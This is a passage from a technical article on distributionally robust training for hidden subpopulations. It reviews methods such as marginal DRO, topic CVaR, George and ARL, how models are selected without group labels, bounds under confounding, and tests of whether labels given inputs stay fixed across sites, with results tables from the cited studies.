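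In a harder test, Duchi and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,500 red wines to predict a quality score from chemical measurements, then tested it on white wines. With α = 0.15, marginal DRO had a lower loss than both baselines at every test group size, including the whole set of white wines. This held for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300, so the result did not depend on careful tuning.

No guarantee covers this case, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines and the relation between chemistry and quality probably differs between the two. The experiment suggests that robust training can help with a new but similar population, though it tested only one pair of populations. For groups smaller than the whole test set, Duchi and colleagues also had to measure the joint worst-case loss, since each wine had only one score.

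### The recidivism results

The third real dataset, COMPAS, records people convicted of crimes and whether they reoffended. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, over 100 random splits. They set α to 0.4 and used the same ridge penalty, tuned for ERM, in every method. Each of seven yes-or-no attributes split the test data into two groups, and the table gives the error rate in the worse group. The last four columns give the change from ERM in percentage points.

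| Attribute | ERM error (%) | Joint, p = 2 | Joint, p = 1 | Marginal, L = 0.01 | Marginal, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
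| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO with p = 2 had error rates between 46.6% and 48.8%, little better than random guessing. Reoffending is hard to predict from these records, so many of the largest losses come from people whose outcomes were unexpected.

Marginal DRO did slightly better than ERM on six of the seven attributes. The exception was "young", where ERM's error was highest. The paper's text reports the largest improvement as 3%, for the split between young and old, but the largest reduction in its table is 2.6 points, for "other race".

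With L = 0.001, the reported 95% intervals exclude zero for the six attributes that improved. These intervals measure variation between random splits of the same dataset, so they are weaker evidence of how the method would perform on new people.

Lowering L from 0.01 to 0.001 improved all seven figures. Since L = 0 gives ERM, the best model was close to the ERM model, and any gain over ERM must disappear as L approaches zero. Duchi and colleagues report both values instead of one chosen on held-out data, so the table is better evidence of what a good L can achieve than of what a developer would get.

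### Topics as groups

Dividing the examples into a few groups and giving every member of a group the same weight also stops the adversary from selecting isolated examples, and it requires less computation than marginal DRO.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, did this for text. They mixed 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews with varying amounts of news, trained a model on the mixture, and measured its perplexity on reviews alone. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, so lower is better. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32. When reviews made up 10% of the training data, ordinary training gave 43.

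Topic CVaR uses a standard algorithm to sort sentences into ten topics. During training, it ranks the topics by their average loss so far and gives the worst ones up to 1/α times their usual weight until it has used up the total weight. Each update needs only a few running averages, so the method works with the same small batches as ordinary training.

In the mixture with 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity by 5.5 points. It came close to a version given information about which sentences were reviews. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data.

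Grouping sentences by topic was essential. When Oren and colleagues let the adversary weight each sentence separately, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst group could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

The choice of loss also mattered. News is inherently less predictable than restaurant reviews, so an adversary that uses the raw loss concentrates on news even when the model cannot improve there. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of each topic's unpredictability, computed with a simple model of word pairs. Without the subtraction, the model was less robust when reviews were rare. The method is similar to minimax regret but needs less computation, because it uses one reference loss per topic instead of one for every possible distribution.

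Setting α wrongly raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. Training became unstable at very small α, so Oren and colleagues used α = 0.2 even when reviews made up only 10% of the data.

A language model predicts the sentence itself, so there is no separate label. The topic depends on the whole sentence, so topic CVaR does not protect against covariate shift in the strict sense. It assumes that the distribution of sentences within each topic stays fixed.

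### Clusters of learned features

For images, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for groups inside a trained network. Their method, George, has two steps:

1. Train a network by ERM, take the values in its last hidden layer for each image, and cluster the images of each class separately.
2. Train a new network to minimise the highest average loss of any cluster.

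The first step relies on the fact that the network's prediction depends only on the features. If two kinds of image in the same class have the same distribution of features, the network must therefore be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy means that the features are distributed differently, so clustering may be able to separate the two kinds.

Two of their benchmarks contain a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of each appear on the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond faces are male. In a third benchmark, the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five, with 95% of the eights removed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

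| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, George | Overall, ERM | Overall, George |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| Digits | 93.9 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 98.1 |

The quality of the clusters limits the gain. On CelebA, training with the true groups reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst group. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its images showed blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pretrained image model, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, the pretrained features did worse than the ERM network's features, so developers cannot rely on one source of features for every task.

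George clusters each class separately, so its weights depend on the label, and its adversary can make blond faces more common. That is a covariate shift only if the image completely determines the label.

### A second model that chooses the weights

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, avoid groups altogether. In their method, ARL, a second model plays the adversary. It receives an example's input and label and returns a number f between 0 and 1, and the example's weight is

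1 + n·f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The two models train in turn, one to lower the weighted loss and the other to raise it. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1. The method has no α, so it gives no guarantee for groups of a stated size.

Using a simple adversary serves the same purpose as requiring smoothness. A large network could learn to pick out individual examples with unlucky labels, while a linear model can only give more weight to broad regions. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets that Lahoti and colleagues used.

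They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The worst group is the one with the lowest AUC among groups defined by race, sex or both. The Adult dataset concerns income, and LSAC concerns passing the bar exam. The table shows the version of joint DRO tuned for overall AUC.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, joint DRO | Worst group, ARL | Overall, ERM | Overall, ARL |
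|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.898 | 0.907 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.748 | 0.743 |

ARL improved both measures on Adult and LSAC, and slightly lowered both on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the COMPAS labels are noisy and that race is hard to infer from the other variables. A linear model guessed race correctly 90% of the time on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. (These accuracies exaggerate the contrast if one race makes up most of a dataset, since always guessing that race would score well.)

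Much of ARL's benefit on Adult seems to come from giving more weight to the rarer label rather than from finding hidden groups. Only 23% of the people in the training data have high incomes, and the adversary gave all of them high weights, even those the model classified correctly. A comparison with fixed weights supports this. For Adult's smallest group, AUC was 0.875 with ERM, 0.883 with weights that balanced the recorded groups, and 0.932 with weights that balanced each combination of group and label, close to ARL's 0.942.

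None of the reported versions gave the adversary all the ordinary inputs without the label, so the experiments don't measure how well this design would work for covariate shift alone.

### Keeping labels out of the weights

| Method | What stops the adversary from chasing noise | Do labels affect the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal DRO | Similar inputs must have similar weights | No |
| Topic CVaR | Sentences in a topic share a weight | Yes, because the topic depends on the predicted text |
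| George | Images in a cluster share a weight | Yes, because each cluster lies within one class |
| ARL | The adversary is a simple model | Yes, as an input to the adversary |

Simple changes would make George and ARL satisfy the fixed-label assumption: George could cluster all the images together, and ARL could hide the label from its adversary. But both methods might then be much worse at finding where a model fails, because the class often carries much of that information when labels are clean. For instance, a cluster of men's faces mixes a few blond men with many dark-haired men, whom the model classifies well.

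*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* limits the adversary to weights that depend only on the model's prediction for each input. For a model of house prices, the adversary can put more weight on houses with high predicted prices, but it must give two houses with the same predicted price the same weight. The weights never depend on the label, so the distribution of labels given inputs stays fixed. Because they depend only on the prediction, the search covers one dimension however many features the input has.

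The training objective adds a penalty to the average squared error. For each threshold s, the penalty takes the total squared error among examples with predictions up to s, subtracts what that total would be if errors were equally large everywhere, and squares the difference. It then averages these squares across thresholds. The penalty is zero when the expected squared error is the same at every predicted value.

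This adversary cannot identify a group with high error if the model's predictions for that group are similar to its predictions for everyone else. In tests on gene-perturbation data, combining this penalty with a method that uses recorded environments gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings. That result does not show how much the penalty helps when no environments are recorded.

A further option is to correct a finished model instead of training a robust one. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, apply this idea to estimates of treatment effects. For an ordinary prediction f, the method searches a chosen class of weight functions w for one under which the predictions are wrong on average, and adjusts f until it finds none. Then

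E[w(X)(Y − f(X))] ≈ 0 for every w in the class

If the density ratio of a covariate shift is in the class, the left side equals the average prediction error after the shift. The correction needs only the model's predictions and some labelled data, so a hospital can use it on a risk score that it has bought and cannot retrain.

The guarantee limits bias rather than loss, so predictions that are too high for half of a group and too low for the other half can still satisfy it. However, the method still aims to predict the true average outcome for each input, whereas robust training may move predictions away from it. Kern and colleagues report a trade-off with efficiency, because specialised methods make better use of the data when the population does not change.

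### Comparisons with ordinary training

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested training methods on hospital records. Their five tasks included predicting death in hospital, long stays and readmission, and their largest dataset had 212,140 patients. They defined groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. The baseline was ERM on all patients, and the alternatives were separate models for each group, balanced sampling, selecting the model by its worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO.

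No approach consistently did better than ERM, whether overall, on the worst group or on individual groups. The exceptions were small; for example, balanced sampling improved the calibration of predictions of death for Black patients. Choosing models by their worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC for predicting death by about 0.007, but did not raise the worst-group AUC and made calibration worse. When groups were defined by age, DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

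The study also shows that comparing groups by raw loss can be misleading. For deaths in hospital, the groups' losses followed their death rates almost exactly. The death rate was 0.6% among patients aged 30 to 45 and 4.1% among those aged 75 to 90, so the older group has a higher loss largely because its outcomes are less certain. Ranking the groups by AUC or calibration gave quite different orders.

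These results do not directly test protection for hidden groups, since every method had access to group membership. A method that has to discover the groups starts with less information, but it might find a combination of attributes on which the model does much worse than on any single attribute. Pfohl and colleagues mention this limit. They also note that they mainly used flexible models and large datasets, where robust training can help least. They fixed the size and learning rate of the DRO networks at the values that suited ERM, which may have put DRO at a disadvantage.

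They advise collecting more data from those groups, or recording variables that make the outcome easier to predict. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also changes the data instead of the training objective. It studies how the proportions of subgroups in the training data affect later performance.

Some recent results are more favourable to hidden-group methods. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* adapts large pretrained models of tabular data using groups that it estimates itself. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 72.57% over five benchmarks, about one point below the 73.66% it reached with the true groups. Group DRO with the true groups reached 71.79%.

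The method with estimated groups did worse in one transfer between populations, which the average does not show. Its performance recovered when it was given the true groups. The paper suggests that the estimated groups may not have matched those used for evaluation. A developer without group labels would have had no direct way to notice the problem.

### Choosing a model when no groups are recorded

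Robust methods have several settings and often improve and then deteriorate during training, so developers have to choose which version of a model to keep. In published comparisons, this choice is usually based on group labels. *ProME* (2026), for example, lists four methods, including Just Train Twice, that train without group labels but use them to select the final model. Only two of its baselines, ERM and a method that infers groups, use no group labels at either stage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) keeps the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a developer without those labels should expect lower accuracy.

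Sohoni and colleagues measured how much the choice of model version matters on Waterbirds by selecting a version for each training method both with and without the true groups of the validation data.

| Training method | How they chose the version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average accuracy | 63.3% |
| ERM | True worst-group accuracy | 68.8% |
| George | Worst-cluster accuracy | 76.2% |
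| George | True worst-group accuracy | 83.8% |

Knowing the true groups added 5.5 points for ERM and 7.6 for George. Most of George's gap disappeared without any group labels when the validation set contained more of the rare birds; choosing by worst-cluster accuracy then gave 83.3%. A developer who cannot label groups may still be able to collect validation data from varied places, so that it includes more examples from rare groups.

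Worst-cluster accuracy is better for ranking models than for reporting their performance. On CelebA, ERM had a worst-cluster accuracy of 56.7% but a true worst-group accuracy of only 40.3%. For George, the figures were 70.8% and 53.7%. Both measures show a similar improvement from ERM to George, but worst-cluster accuracy overstates true worst-group accuracy by more than 16 percentage points for each model.

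Using the same clusters for training and selection is also risky, because a group they miss goes undetected at both stages. Clustering the validation data with different features gives a partly independent check. If labels are noisy, the corrected estimate of the worst-case subpopulation loss is another option.

Lahoti and colleagues instead tuned every setting of ARL for the best overall AUC. This is simple and limits the harm to average performance, but it can still select a version that does badly on a small group.

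Even with group labels, worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure for choosing a model when there are many small groups. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 12 groups, and each group has 25 validation examples, the lowest observed accuracy will typically be about 67% by chance. Choosing the model with the highest minimum therefore partly rewards luck. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) compared seven training methods on images with many combinations of object and style. When there were many groups, choosing models by their average accuracy on the three worst groups was more stable than using only the single worst, and led to better results on all but one of the datasets.

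### Judging a reported gain

The size of a gain depends on the ERM model it is measured against. Sohoni and colleagues report an improvement of up to 22 points on Waterbirds, comparing George at 83.3% with an ERM model at 60.7% that they chose by average accuracy. When both methods use the true groups for model selection, the gap is 15 points. That is still a large improvement, but about a third of the reported gain came from how they selected the models.

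A fair ERM baseline should use the same model size, pretrained features and number of tuning attempts as the robust method. If the robust method's weights depend on labels, the comparison should also include a version of ERM that gives each class equal weight. Otherwise, a gain from balancing the classes can be mistaken for a gain from finding a hidden group.

The test groups should also differ from those used for tuning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group in standard benchmarks while keeping the group labels. On the original CelebA data, one existing method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change. Good results on a fixed set of groups may therefore be a poor guide to performance when the people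 in those groups change.

To test a method on hidden subpopulations, a developer can leave one recorded attribute out of training and tuning and use it only to define groups for the final test. Using several such attributes is better, since a method may happen to protect the one group that the tester picked. The test group also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. With 100 members and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 percentage points either way.

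Evaluations of robust training should also report the change in average performance. On CelebA, George with pretrained features raised worst-group accuracy by 47 points and lowered overall accuracy by 4.2, a tradeoff many developers would accept. On images of skin lesions, George lowered the overall AUC from 0.957 to 0.927, while the AUC for one of the hard groups, benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, barely changed, from 0.875 to 0.876.

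## Checking whether labels given inputs really stay fixed

A marginal set's guarantee can be badly wrong if groups differ in something that nobody recorded, even though the data look normal.

### Two groups with the same input

Suppose all borrowers have identical files but fall into two groups that differ in something the files leave out, such as job security. A classifier is wrong on 10% of the majority, who make up 90% of the population, and on 90% of the minority, who make up the other 10%. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

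The marginal adversary has only one input to weight, so the worst-case subpopulation loss is 18% at every α, although a tenth of the population has an error rate of 90%. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 18% more precise. The joint worst case at α = 0.1 is 100%, which is above the minority's 90%, but it would also be 100% if chance alone caused the errors.

Repeated outcomes for the same people could distinguish these two explanations. Suppose each borrower takes out two loans. If errors are due to chance, the classifier is wrong about both loans for 0.18² ≈ 3.2% of borrowers. If errors come from a hidden minority, it is wrong about both for 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 9%. This check works only if the hidden trait lasts from one loan to the next.

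### When the assumption is plausible

Duchi and colleagues consider the fixed-label assumption appropriate when human annotators produce the label from the input. An annotator who names the animal in a photograph has the same information as the model, so group membership can affect the label only through the picture. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise notes that good human labels are consistent across images.

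The assumption that labels given inputs stay fixed is less plausible if annotators have more information than the model. Suppose a transcriber hears a whole phone call but the model gets five-second clips. The transcriber can use the rest of the call to settle an ambiguous word, so the correct word for the same clip may differ between a bank's callers and a hospital's. Labels can also differ if each group's examples are labeled by different annotators with different habits.

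Outcomes such as repaying a loan, reoffending or falling ill are riskier, because they depend on circumstances that the input may omit.

However, the guarantee holds even if P(y | x) differs between groups, as long as the model's expected loss at each input is no higher in a given group than in the population. For example, a group whose outcomes are unusually easy to predict violates the assumption that P(y | x) is fixed, but the guarantee still covers it.

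### A limit on the effect of a confounder

Let C be the unrecorded variable, and let μ(x, c) be the expected loss for people with input x and hidden value c. Duchi and colleagues call the data at most δ-confounded for a loss if

|μ(x, c) − μ(x)| ≤ δ

for all x and c, apart from combinations with probability zero.

This condition limits how wrong the marginal worst case can be. Take any group with a share of at least α that may differ from the population in both X and C, and suppose that the distribution of labels given X and C together stays fixed. The group's density ratio L(x, c) is at most 1/α and averages to one, so

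E[L(X, C) · μ(X, C)] ≤ E[L(X, C) · μ(X)] + δ

In the first term on the right, the loss no longer depends on C. We can therefore average L over the hidden values at each input, which gives a weight on inputs alone. This weight is still at most 1/α and still averages to one, so the marginal adversary could have chosen it. Hence

worst case with confounding ≤ marginal worst case + δ

In the example, the conditional risk is 0.18 overall, 0.10 for the majority and 0.90 for the minority. The larger gap from the overall risk is the minority's, so δ = 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. The bound is 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.90, which equals the minority's error rate, so no smaller allowance would work in general.

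The bound is less accurate when α is larger than the hidden group's share:

| Minimum share α | Marginal worst case | True worst case | Marginal + δ | Joint worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 26% | 90% | 36% |

At α = 0.5, the worst group contains the whole minority and four times as many people from the majority, so its error rate is only 26%. The joint worst case is also an upper bound, because any reweighting of X and C produces a reweighting of inputs and labels under the same cap. An auditor can therefore use the smaller of the last two columns.

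δ is hard to choose because the data contain no record of C. One way to gauge its scale is to treat a recorded variable as hidden. For example, a lender could retrain the model without education, then measure how much the loss varies with education among people whose other inputs are similar. This gives a plausible size for the effect of one omitted variable, but the real confounder could have a larger effect.

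The lender can also calculate how large δ can get before the model becomes unacceptable. In the earlier five-input example, the marginal worst case at α = 0.25 was 0.248. If the highest acceptable loss is 0.30, the model remains acceptable as long as δ is at most 0.052.

### Training with an allowance for confounding

Marginal DRO requires similar inputs to have similar weights. To allow for a confounder c, Duchi and colleagues write the adversary's weight as h(x) + f(x, c), where h is smooth and f is small but otherwise unrestricted. When p = 2, |f(x, c)| is at most δ. This bound matches the definition of δ because the adversary's best weight is then proportional to the amount by which the risk exceeds η, so a confounder that changes the risk by δ changes the weight in proportion.

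Two examples with identical inputs may now differ in weight by as much as 2δ. In the training objective, which moves loss between examples, the penalty for moving loss becomes

(1/(εn²)) Σᵢⱼ (L‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + 2δ) Bᵢⱼ

At δ = 0, this is the original marginal penalty. As δ grows, moving loss adds a larger penalty, even between identical inputs. Once δ is large enough, no move lowers the objective, which then equals that of joint DRO.

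In the earlier three-point example, A and B had nearly identical inputs but losses of 1 and 0, while C was far away and had a loss of 0.8. With η = 0.5 and L/ε = 1, the weights change as follows:

| 2δ/ε | Share of weight on A | Share of weight on C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 59% |
| 1.4 or more | 62% | 38% |

Without the allowance, the method attributes A's high loss to noise because B had a low loss with almost the same input. With a large allowance, A may belong to a hidden group that excludes B, so the method keeps most of A's loss. However, it then averages out less of the noise.

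Duchi and colleagues tested this in a version of their regression problem where a hidden variable C, with values between −1 and 1, replaces the noise on the right-hand side. The line of slope 1 has an average loss of 0.6 there, but its loss is 0 for people with C = 0 and 1 for people with C = 1 or −1. They trained with α = 0.1 and several values of δ, then measured the loss on the worst 5% separately for each value of C.

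When the hidden variable had a stronger effect, training with a larger δ gave a lower worst-case loss, roughly as the theory predicts. ERM and joint DRO did worse than the methods that allowed for an intermediate amount of confounding. The result supports a setting between the marginal and joint extremes, but it does not show how to find the right δ when C is unknown.

### How often the relation changes

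In most of the tabular transfers where accuracy fell sharply, Liu and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to changes in labels given inputs, but the share due to these changes varied widely between tasks. The table gives examples from their study; they constructed the shift in the last row.

| Task and transfer | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labels given inputs |
|---|---|---|
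| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

In the last row, Liu and colleagues reversed the proportions of two age groups from 80:20 to 20:80. No density ratio exceeds 4, so a marginal set over age with α = 0.25 covers this shift. The 11-point fall shows that a change in inputs alone can reduce performance substantially. But Liu and colleagues had to construct this shift, because input changes were prominent only over time among the natural shifts they studied.

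These figures are not estimates of how often the assumption fails between subpopulations. Liu and colleagues chose the examples to cover a range of shifts, and calculated their overall percentages only from transfers where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Most of the transfers were between places, which can differ in wages, laws and language.

Their results are more favourable to the assumption for demographic groups within one dataset. They trained a model on the largest group by sex and race in each of five standard benchmarks, including COMPAS, and tested it on the smallest. They measured relative regret, which is the model's error on the test group minus the lowest achievable error there, divided by that lowest error. This regret was small on all five benchmarks, so they concluded that the relation between inputs and labels was largely the same in these groups.

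Low regret is a weaker condition than the marginal guarantee requires. If 10% of borrowers with a given file default in one group and 40% in another, the best prediction for that file is "repays" in both groups. A model that predicts "repays" therefore has no regret in either group, but its error rate is four times as high in the second.

The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. Changes in labels given inputs were still the most common kind of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model class and its tuning mattered more than the choice of uncertainty set or radius.

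### Evidence from repeated experiments

Replication studies provide a stricter test because researchers try to run the same experiment in the same way with different people. In these studies, a treatment's effect on people with given characteristics, rather than a model's loss, is the quantity that may change.

In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) reweighted the participants in replications of behavioural experiments to resemble those in the original studies. They found little evidence that differences in recorded characteristics explained much of the disagreement between results. In some cases the estimates were too noisy to tell, but in others there was strong evidence that unrecorded characteristics or conditions mattered.

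*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined this on a larger scale, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The data came from two projects, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project, in which laboratories followed common protocols. For each pair of sites, the paper predicted the result at one site using the full data from the other site but only the participants' characteristics from the site being predicted.

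Intervals that assumed identical populations contained the actual result less often than their nominal 95%. Intervals that adjusted for covariate shift also contained it less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than the unadjusted intervals. So the covariate shift assumption failed even though the laboratories tried to keep everything the same. The recorded characteristics were mostly demographic, such as age, sex, education and political ideology, and more detailed records might have explained more.

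They also found that the size of the input shift helps predict the size of the remaining shift, provided that both are on a comparable scale. They measured the input shift as

t_X = √( average over characteristics of (difference in means)² / variance )

To measure the remaining shift, they took the part of the change in the effect that the characteristics did not explain and divided it by the standard deviation of the corresponding unexplained variation between people. This second measure was usually no larger than t_X.

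They explain this with a model in which many small, independent disturbances raise or lower the probability of different kinds of people. These disturbances move the averages of recorded and unrecorded characteristics by similar amounts, relative to each characteristic's spread. Random assignment to treatment adds variation between outcomes, and the disturbances do not affect this added variation, so the standardised shift in the treatment effect tends to be smaller.

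The paper warns against applying its random-disturbance model when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. A hidden subgroup chosen because the predictor does badly on it resembles a collection of small random disturbances even less. In the shared-input example, the input shift between the groups is zero, but the error rate rises from 10% to 90%.

### Testing with labels from two sites

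If a developer has labelled data from the original population P and a new population Q, the simplest check is to compare the model's loss on similar inputs from both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses this comparison to decompose the total change in loss.

Write μ_P(x) and μ_Q(x) for the model's conditional risk at each site. The comparison needs a distribution S over inputs that both sites have. Cai and colleagues give each input a density proportional to

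p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is high only where both sites have many examples. The change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| E_S[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P] | Hard inputs that both sites share become more common |
| E_S[μ_Q − μ_P] | The loss changes at the same inputs |
| E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q] | The new site has inputs that were rare or absent before, and the model does badly on them |

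For example, suppose there are three types of input:

| Input | Share at P | Share at Q | Share in S | Error at P | Error at Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | unknown | 40% |

The error rate rises from 14% to 27%. The average over S is 15% with P's error rates and 20% with Q's. Of the 13-point rise, 1 point comes from harder shared inputs, 5 from changes in labels given inputs, and 7 from new inputs.

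The developer can estimate these terms without fitting μ:

1. Compute the model's losses on labelled examples from both sites that played no part in training.
2. Train a second classifier to guess from the input alone which site an example came from.
3. If there are equally many examples from each site, weight each one by the probability that the classifier gives to the other site. Unequal samples need a correction to the weights.
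4. Compare the weighted average losses. Their difference estimates the middle term.

Cai and colleagues prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples under suitable conditions, so the developer can compute a confidence interval. If the interval for the middle term excludes zero, that is evidence that the fixed-label assumption is false for these two sites.

An estimate near zero is less informative. If the error rises by 5 points on half of the shared inputs and falls by 5 points on the other half, the middle term is zero, but the worst-case loss may have changed. Liu and colleagues look for such regions by fitting a separate prediction model for each site and training a shallow decision tree to find inputs on which the two models disagree. The models for California and Puerto Rico disagreed strongly on college-educated people in business, legal and educational jobs.

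A recorded attribute that the model doesn't use, such as job security in a lender's audit file, can define the two populations in place of a second site. The test then shows whether that attribute is a confounder, but it cannot rule out other confounders.

### The need for overlapping inputs

We can't tell from the three-input example whether labels changed at x₃, because the original site has no examples of that input. The 40% error rate there may be due to a different relation between inputs and labels, or the model may have learned nothing about x₃. Cai and colleagues attribute all of this error to a change in inputs, so a small middle term is evidence that labels given inputs stayed fixed only for the inputs that both sites share.

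Overlap also limits which variables can go in X. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler point out that an analyst cannot include country if the two studies took place in different countries, because no person in one study would have a counterpart in the other. With many input variables, the classifier in step 2 may identify the site almost perfectly. Most weights are then close to zero, and the comparison depends on a few unusual examples.

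Using fewer variables or a learned summary of the input makes overlap easier to achieve, but it changes the assumption being tested. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, which trains a network's features to look alike at both sites. On satellite images, DANN reduced the loss from shifts in the features compared with ERM, but the loss from changed labels given the features was much larger. Labels can stay fixed given the full image and still change given a summary, because the summary may discard details that distinguish two kinds of image.

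### What to do when labels have changed

The decomposition helps in choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained an employment classifier on West Virginia census data without education as an input, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the decomposition attributed much of the fall to a change in labels given inputs. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They had left out education deliberately, so the example shows that the method can detect a known confounder, but it doesn't show how often confounders occur.

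Reweighting worked when only the inputs had shifted. On training data with too many people aged 25 or under, it raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. It could not correct the shift when the training data contained nobody older than 25, because there were no older people to give more weight to. In that case, new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

Liu and colleagues found that English proficiency was a missing variable for Puerto Rico. Adding it to the inputs cut the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a variable that makes labels stable between one pair of places may not do so for another. They also found that 250 new labelled examples from the region where the two prediction models disagreed helped more than 250 random examples from Puerto Rico.

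### With unlabelled target data only

A developer often has inputs from the new site but no labels yet. From these inputs, the developer can check overlap and estimate E_Q[μ_P(X)], the loss the model would have if labels given inputs had stayed the same, but cannot tell whether they did. In the shared-input example, the minority's unlabelled files are identical to everyone else's.

The pattern that Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler found suggests a rough range for the new loss:

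E_Q[μ_P(X)] ± t_X · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the loss around μ_P(X) at the original site. If the predicted error rate is 20%, s is 0.4 and t_X is 0.1, the range is 16% to 24%. In the replication data, intervals of this kind reached the intended 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. Applying the formula to a model's loss extrapolates from this evidence, which concerns experimental effects.

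Collecting a few labels is safer. With 250 randomly chosen labelled examples and an error rate of 20%, the 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. A sample of that size would easily reveal a rise in the error rate to 40%, though it might miss a subgroup on which the model does badly. Liu and colleagues also found that choosing model settings with a small labelled sample from the target made DRO and models built from many decision trees much more accurate.

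### Sets between marginal and joint

Some recent methods use unlabelled target inputs to limit how the inputs may shift, while still allowing labels given inputs to change. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* builds its set around two reference distributions. One is the labelled source distribution P_S. The other, P_T°, combines the target's inputs with the source's labels given inputs. The adversary may choose any distribution Q of inputs and labels that is close enough to both:

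D(Q‖P_S) ≤ ρ_S and D′(Q‖P_T°) ≤ ρ_T

D and D′ are divergences, possibly of different kinds. The true target distribution has the same inputs as P_T°, so its distance from P_T° comes only from changed labels. If D′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this distance is the divergence between the two label distributions at each input, averaged over the target's inputs. The radius ρ_T therefore limits label changes, much as δ does. But δ limits the change in loss at every input, while ρ_T limits an average, so ρ_T can allow a large change if it affects few people.

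In the shared-input example, the two reference distributions are identical. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise the error rate from 18% to about 37%. Reaching the minority's error rate of 90% would take a radius of about 1.24.

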